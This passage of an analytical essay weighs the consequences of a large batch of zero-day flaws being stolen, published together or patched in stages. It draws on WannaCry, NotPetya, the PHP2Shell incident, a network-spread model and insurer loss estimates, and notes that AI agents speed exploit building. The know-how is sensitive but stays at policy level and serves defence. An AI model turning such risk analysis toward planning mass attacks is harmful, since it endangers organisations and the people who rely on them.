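Attackers began using the collection almost immediately. Within about two weeks, people scanning the internet had found a backdoor from the leak on tens of thousands of machines. On 12 May, four weeks after publication, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread between machines. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Europol. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher limited the damage within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

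NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies mainly through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using two leaked exploits, including EternalBlue, and stolen passwords. The passwords let it reach machines that already had the Windows fix. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no reliable way to recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

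This happened even though Microsoft had released a fix for EternalBlue in March 2017, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. EternalBlue was therefore already an n-day when the public could first use it. If the leak had come before the fix, nobody could have installed one in the first weeks.

A stolen list of an AI company's unfixed flaws would be less ready to use than the finished, tested tools the Shadow Brokers published, because the thief would still have to build most of the exploits. AI agents can do part of that work quickly, so for the easier flaws, the first mass attack could come sooner after a leak than the four weeks it took in 2017.

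If the thief kept the list secret, the first weeks would look like any other quiet attack. But unlike victims of an ordinary zero-day, a company that noticed the theft would know exactly which flaws were at risk and could warn every software maker affected within hours. The makers would then have to decide which flaws to fix first without knowing which ones the thief had chosen to use.

### Defenders publish everything on one day

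Few defenders would choose to publish a large batch of zero-days before fixes were ready, but it could happen if many disclosure deadlines expired together or if an embargo covering several products was broken. The PHP2Shell flaws give some idea of the first days after such a release, although there were only two of them and PHP released fixes when they were published.

In the first hours, many owners besides the British government shut down systems that nobody had attacked. The drinks company Asahi closed some of its websites in Japan, and the telecoms company Orange suspended access to some of its own in France, according to ITPro's *'I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time'*. Marsh Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, found that these precautionary outages, rather than break-ins, caused most of the early losses. Cueto (2026), in *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy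 triggers*, therefore advises brokers to check whether a policy covers owners who voluntarily disconnect a system.

Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* reports that owners upgraded roughly 4.3 million PHP services on 22 October and about as many on the 23rd, but the pace then fell sharply. Nearly a week after disclosure, 32.5 million services still reported a vulnerable version, about three quarters of those that reported any version.

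Shutting down vulnerable systems would be less effective and more disruptive if many flaws came out at once. A company can take its website offline for a day and keep its offices running. If the flaws also affect its firewalls, email and operating systems, the company can't disconnect all of them without closing. To stay open, managers would have to leave some systems exposed, probably with little idea which flaws attackers had exploited.

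Over the next few weeks, attackers would probably concentrate on the flaws that were easiest to exploit on many systems, as they did with WordPress in July. Software makers would release fixes at different times, and administrators would have to divide their time among them. Publishing the flaws together could also start dozens of insurance deadlines on the same day. According to Hinton, one type of policy from the insurer Chubb gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw.

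Months later, the remaining victims would mostly be organisations with old or forgotten systems. Some of the earlier break-ins would only then become known.

Publishing the flaws, unlike keeping them secret, lets everyone block or look for attacks, including firewall providers and security companies that the finder would never have thought to warn. If an attacker already has most of the batch, publishing it also ends the attacker's monopoly and shows defenders where to look. But it gives every other attacker the same information, so it makes sense only if fixes are close or attacks have begun.

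### Defenders release fixes in stages

Suppose instead that defenders release fixes for the 100 flaws in ten weekly groups of ten. In the first hours after each release, attackers study the new fixes while owners install them. The total work is the same as in a single release, but it is spread out enough for people to plan for it. Within a few weeks, most browsers and other software that updates itself will be protected against the flaws fixed in the early groups. Slower organisations will still be installing the last fixes months later.

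Staggering the fixes leaves some flaws open longer. If one group of fixes is released immediately and the others follow at one-week intervals, the average flaw waits four and a half weeks. At the hypothetical rediscovery rate of 50% a year, other people would find about six of the 100 flaws before the flaws were fixed, and some of those people would report them. Publishing all 100 without fixes would reveal every one to attackers on the first day.

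A long schedule is less attractive if the flaws might not stay secret. A theft in the second week could expose 80 of them at once. A long schedule also gives people inside the embargo more time to leak something, as happened with PHP.

The order in which defenders release fixes matters as well as the speed. Fixing one flaw can break an exploit chain, so defenders who know how the flaws combine could start with those that appear in the most chains. They should also release fixes for similar mistakes together. PHP2Shell prompted the search that found the Java flaw, and an attacker could just as easily have thought of that search.

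### How an attack spreads once it is inside

All four cases become worse if one compromised machine leads to others. Faghani, whose queue model describes the growth of repair backlogs, adds a second model for how an attack spreads through an organisation's connected systems. An attack dies out if:

κ × ρ(M) < δ

Each entry in the table M measures how easily an attacker who controls one system can take over another. The entry is larger if the two systems are strongly connected, for example because two servers share an administrator's password, and if the second system has more unfixed flaws. It is smaller if the organisation has segmented its network, or divided it so that systems can't freely reach each other. The spectral radius, ρ(M), is a single number calculated from the whole table that measures how strongly the network passes on an attack. κ scales the overall strength of spread, and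 δ is the rate at which defenders isolate or clean compromised systems.

The effect of unfixed flaws levels off. In Faghani's main simulations, a system with B unfixed flaws has a susceptibility of:

1 − e^(−0.55 × B)

Suppose that every system connects to ten others, that a takeover crosses each connection at a rate of 0.1 a day if the next system is fully susceptible, and that defenders need four days to clean a system. Early in the attack, each compromised system then takes over this many others before someone cleans it:

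| Unfixed flaws per system | Ordinary network | Connections weakened by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3.74 | 1.50 |

An attack dies out if each compromised system infects fewer than one other on average, and grows if it infects more than one. Segmentation is enough to stop the attack when each system has one unfixed flaw, but only slows it when each has five. A large batch of zero-days could therefore defeat precautions that had worked for years, even if nobody had weakened them. Defenders would have to clean systems faster, which is hardest when everyone needs the same responders.

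The formula assumes the number of flaws changes slowly compared with the attack. This assumption fits a batch fairly well, because the number jumps when the attacker gets the flaws and then hardly changes for days.

The simulation behind Faghani's backlog figures also measured how far attacks spread. In a network where a few hubs had most of the connections, doubling repair capacity left 66% of systems, weighted by importance, compromised at the end. Weakening connections by 60% left 83%, and doing both left 62%. Faghani suggests in the abstract that segmentation can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these results faster repair worked better.

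The percentages are poor evidence of what would happen in a real company, because Faghani assumed the strength of the connections too and used no real data. Even with both defences, attackers took over 20% of the network in fewer than three of the simulation's 70 time steps. Real companies survive for years with unfixed flaws, so the chosen values are probably too pessimistic for ordinary conditions. The condition for spread is more useful, because it shows what an organisation would need to measure.

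### What it might cost

Published estimates mostly cover one flaw or one provider, and their totals differ by a factor of more than 100.

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute estimated that the worst plausible worm would cause about $50 billion in damage, according to Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*. They imagined a worm that attacked common Windows services in the United States and carried a highly destructive payload. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion and objects that people already rebuilt their Windows computers regularly, so companies had budgeted for much of the cost. But a company that can keep working while it rebuilds a few machines each week would have to stop if it had to rebuild all of them on the same day.

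*Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (Lloyd's, 2017) describes two scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published with the modelling company Cyence. In one, an analyst leaves a printed report on a train. The report describes a flaw in every version of an operating system with 45% of the market, and criminals buy copies of the report. In the other, activists sabotage the software that runs a cloud provider's servers. A later scenario (Lloyd's, 2023) involves an attack on a major payments system.

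| Estimate | Event | Loss | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson, 2004 | A destructive Windows worm | $52–103 billion | Direct damage in the United States |
| Lloyd's, 2017 | A leaked operating-system flaw | $9.7–28.7 billion on average, from a large to an extreme event | Direct expenses |
| Lloyd's, 2017 | Sabotage of a cloud provider | $4.6–53 billion on average, from a large to an extreme event | Direct expenses |
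| Lloyd's, 2023 | An attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion | Lost economic output over five years |

The 2023 total is so much larger partly because it includes the effects on 107 countries' economies. That total is less than 1% of world output over the five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* gives $2.2 trillion for the mildest version. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged nobody had seen attacks of this kind.

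The 2017 estimates, by contrast, are probably too low, because they leave out property damage, injuries, lost customers and harm to reputation. They are also very uncertain. The average estimated loss from an extreme cloud failure was $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. For comparison, the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, so Weaver and Paxson's worm would have done about a year's worth of that damage in one event.

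These figures cannot simply be multiplied by the number of flaws in a batch. Suppose that a flaw exposing 20% of organisations would cause a loss of $10 billion. Three such flaws, if independent, would expose 2.44 times as many organisations, not three times as many, because some organisations would be exposed to more than one flaw. The loss would be about $24 billion if being exposed to several flaws did no more damage than being exposed to one. If staff shortages then doubled everyone's recovery time, and losses grew in proportion to that time, the total would be about $49 billion. Whether a batch would cost more or less than the same flaws released separately therefore depends largely on how well responders cope with the extra work.

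The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that AI makes people more likely to find and attack weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. Banks share software, cloud services and payment networks. If several banks couldn't make payments on the same day, their customers couldn't pay their own bills, other banks might run short of cash, and some might have to sell assets at low prices. The IMF doesn't estimate how large the losses would be.

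In May, the IMF thought two things still limited the danger: the strongest AI models weren't widely available, and outsiders couldn't read the code of specialised financial software, which made it harder to attack than open-source software. The first protection had weakened by August, when the open-weight model GLM-5.3 appeared. The second may weaken too, since agents can already search programs for flaws without their source code. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) treats the scale of attacks as a bigger concern than new kinds of attack, and recommends controls that contain a break-in. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) also calls for exercises in which the whole financial system rehearses an AI-assisted attack.

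*Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos*, by the insurance-modelling company CyberCube, estimates the chance that cyber insurers' claims will exceed expectations in a given year. It gives a 25% chance of a 10-point rise in the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums, and a 10% chance of a 20-point rise. It gives a 30-point rise a chance of only a few per cent, though the US industry had one in 2019 as ransomware spread. These estimates come from CyberCube's existing model settings, which the company was reviewing because of Mythos.

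Cyber insurance premiums totalled close to $15 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Uddagiri, so a 30-point rise in claims as a percentage of premiums would mean about $4.5 billion in extra claims. Insurance would not cover most of the damage from a large batch. In the 2017 Lloyd's scenario for a leaked flaw, policies covered only 7% of the extreme loss. Hinton (2026, *Swiss Re*) reports the reinsurer's view that extreme cyber losses are by definition too large for private companies to carry. This is partly a matter of definition, so it doesn't help estimate how likely such losses are.

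Uninsured losses would be hardest on small companies. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses because they have weaker security and less access to restricted AI models. Several weeks offline could bankrupt a small company, while a large one might survive.

After PHP2Shell, insurers expected losses to build up over time. Howard (2026), in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, reports that the rating agency AM Best warned that attackers might wait before acting and that court cases could prolong the costs. CyberCube expected the risk to shrink as owners installed fixes, and did not expect one catastrophic event. These forecasts are about two flaws that had fixes from the first day, so they are much weaker evidence about a batch without fixes.

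### Would attackers do it, and would the exploits work?

Attackers rarely want a conspicuous mass attack, because a spy loses access once victims notice and a criminal needs victims who can still pay. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* confirms that attacks spreading to thousands of organisations are rare. But a single exception can cause a catastrophe. The US and British governments blamed one such attack, NotPetya, on the Russian military, which did not need its victims to pay.

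Exploits also fail on varied systems. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, told customers that taking over PHP servers would require weeks or months of work that doesn't transfer between versions, Hinton reports. But many of the vulnerable servers run exactly the same version, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, and Henriques says that crashing a server "takes an afternoon". Variety therefore protects data much better than it protects services, and a saboteur with a batch of flaws might only need to crash servers.
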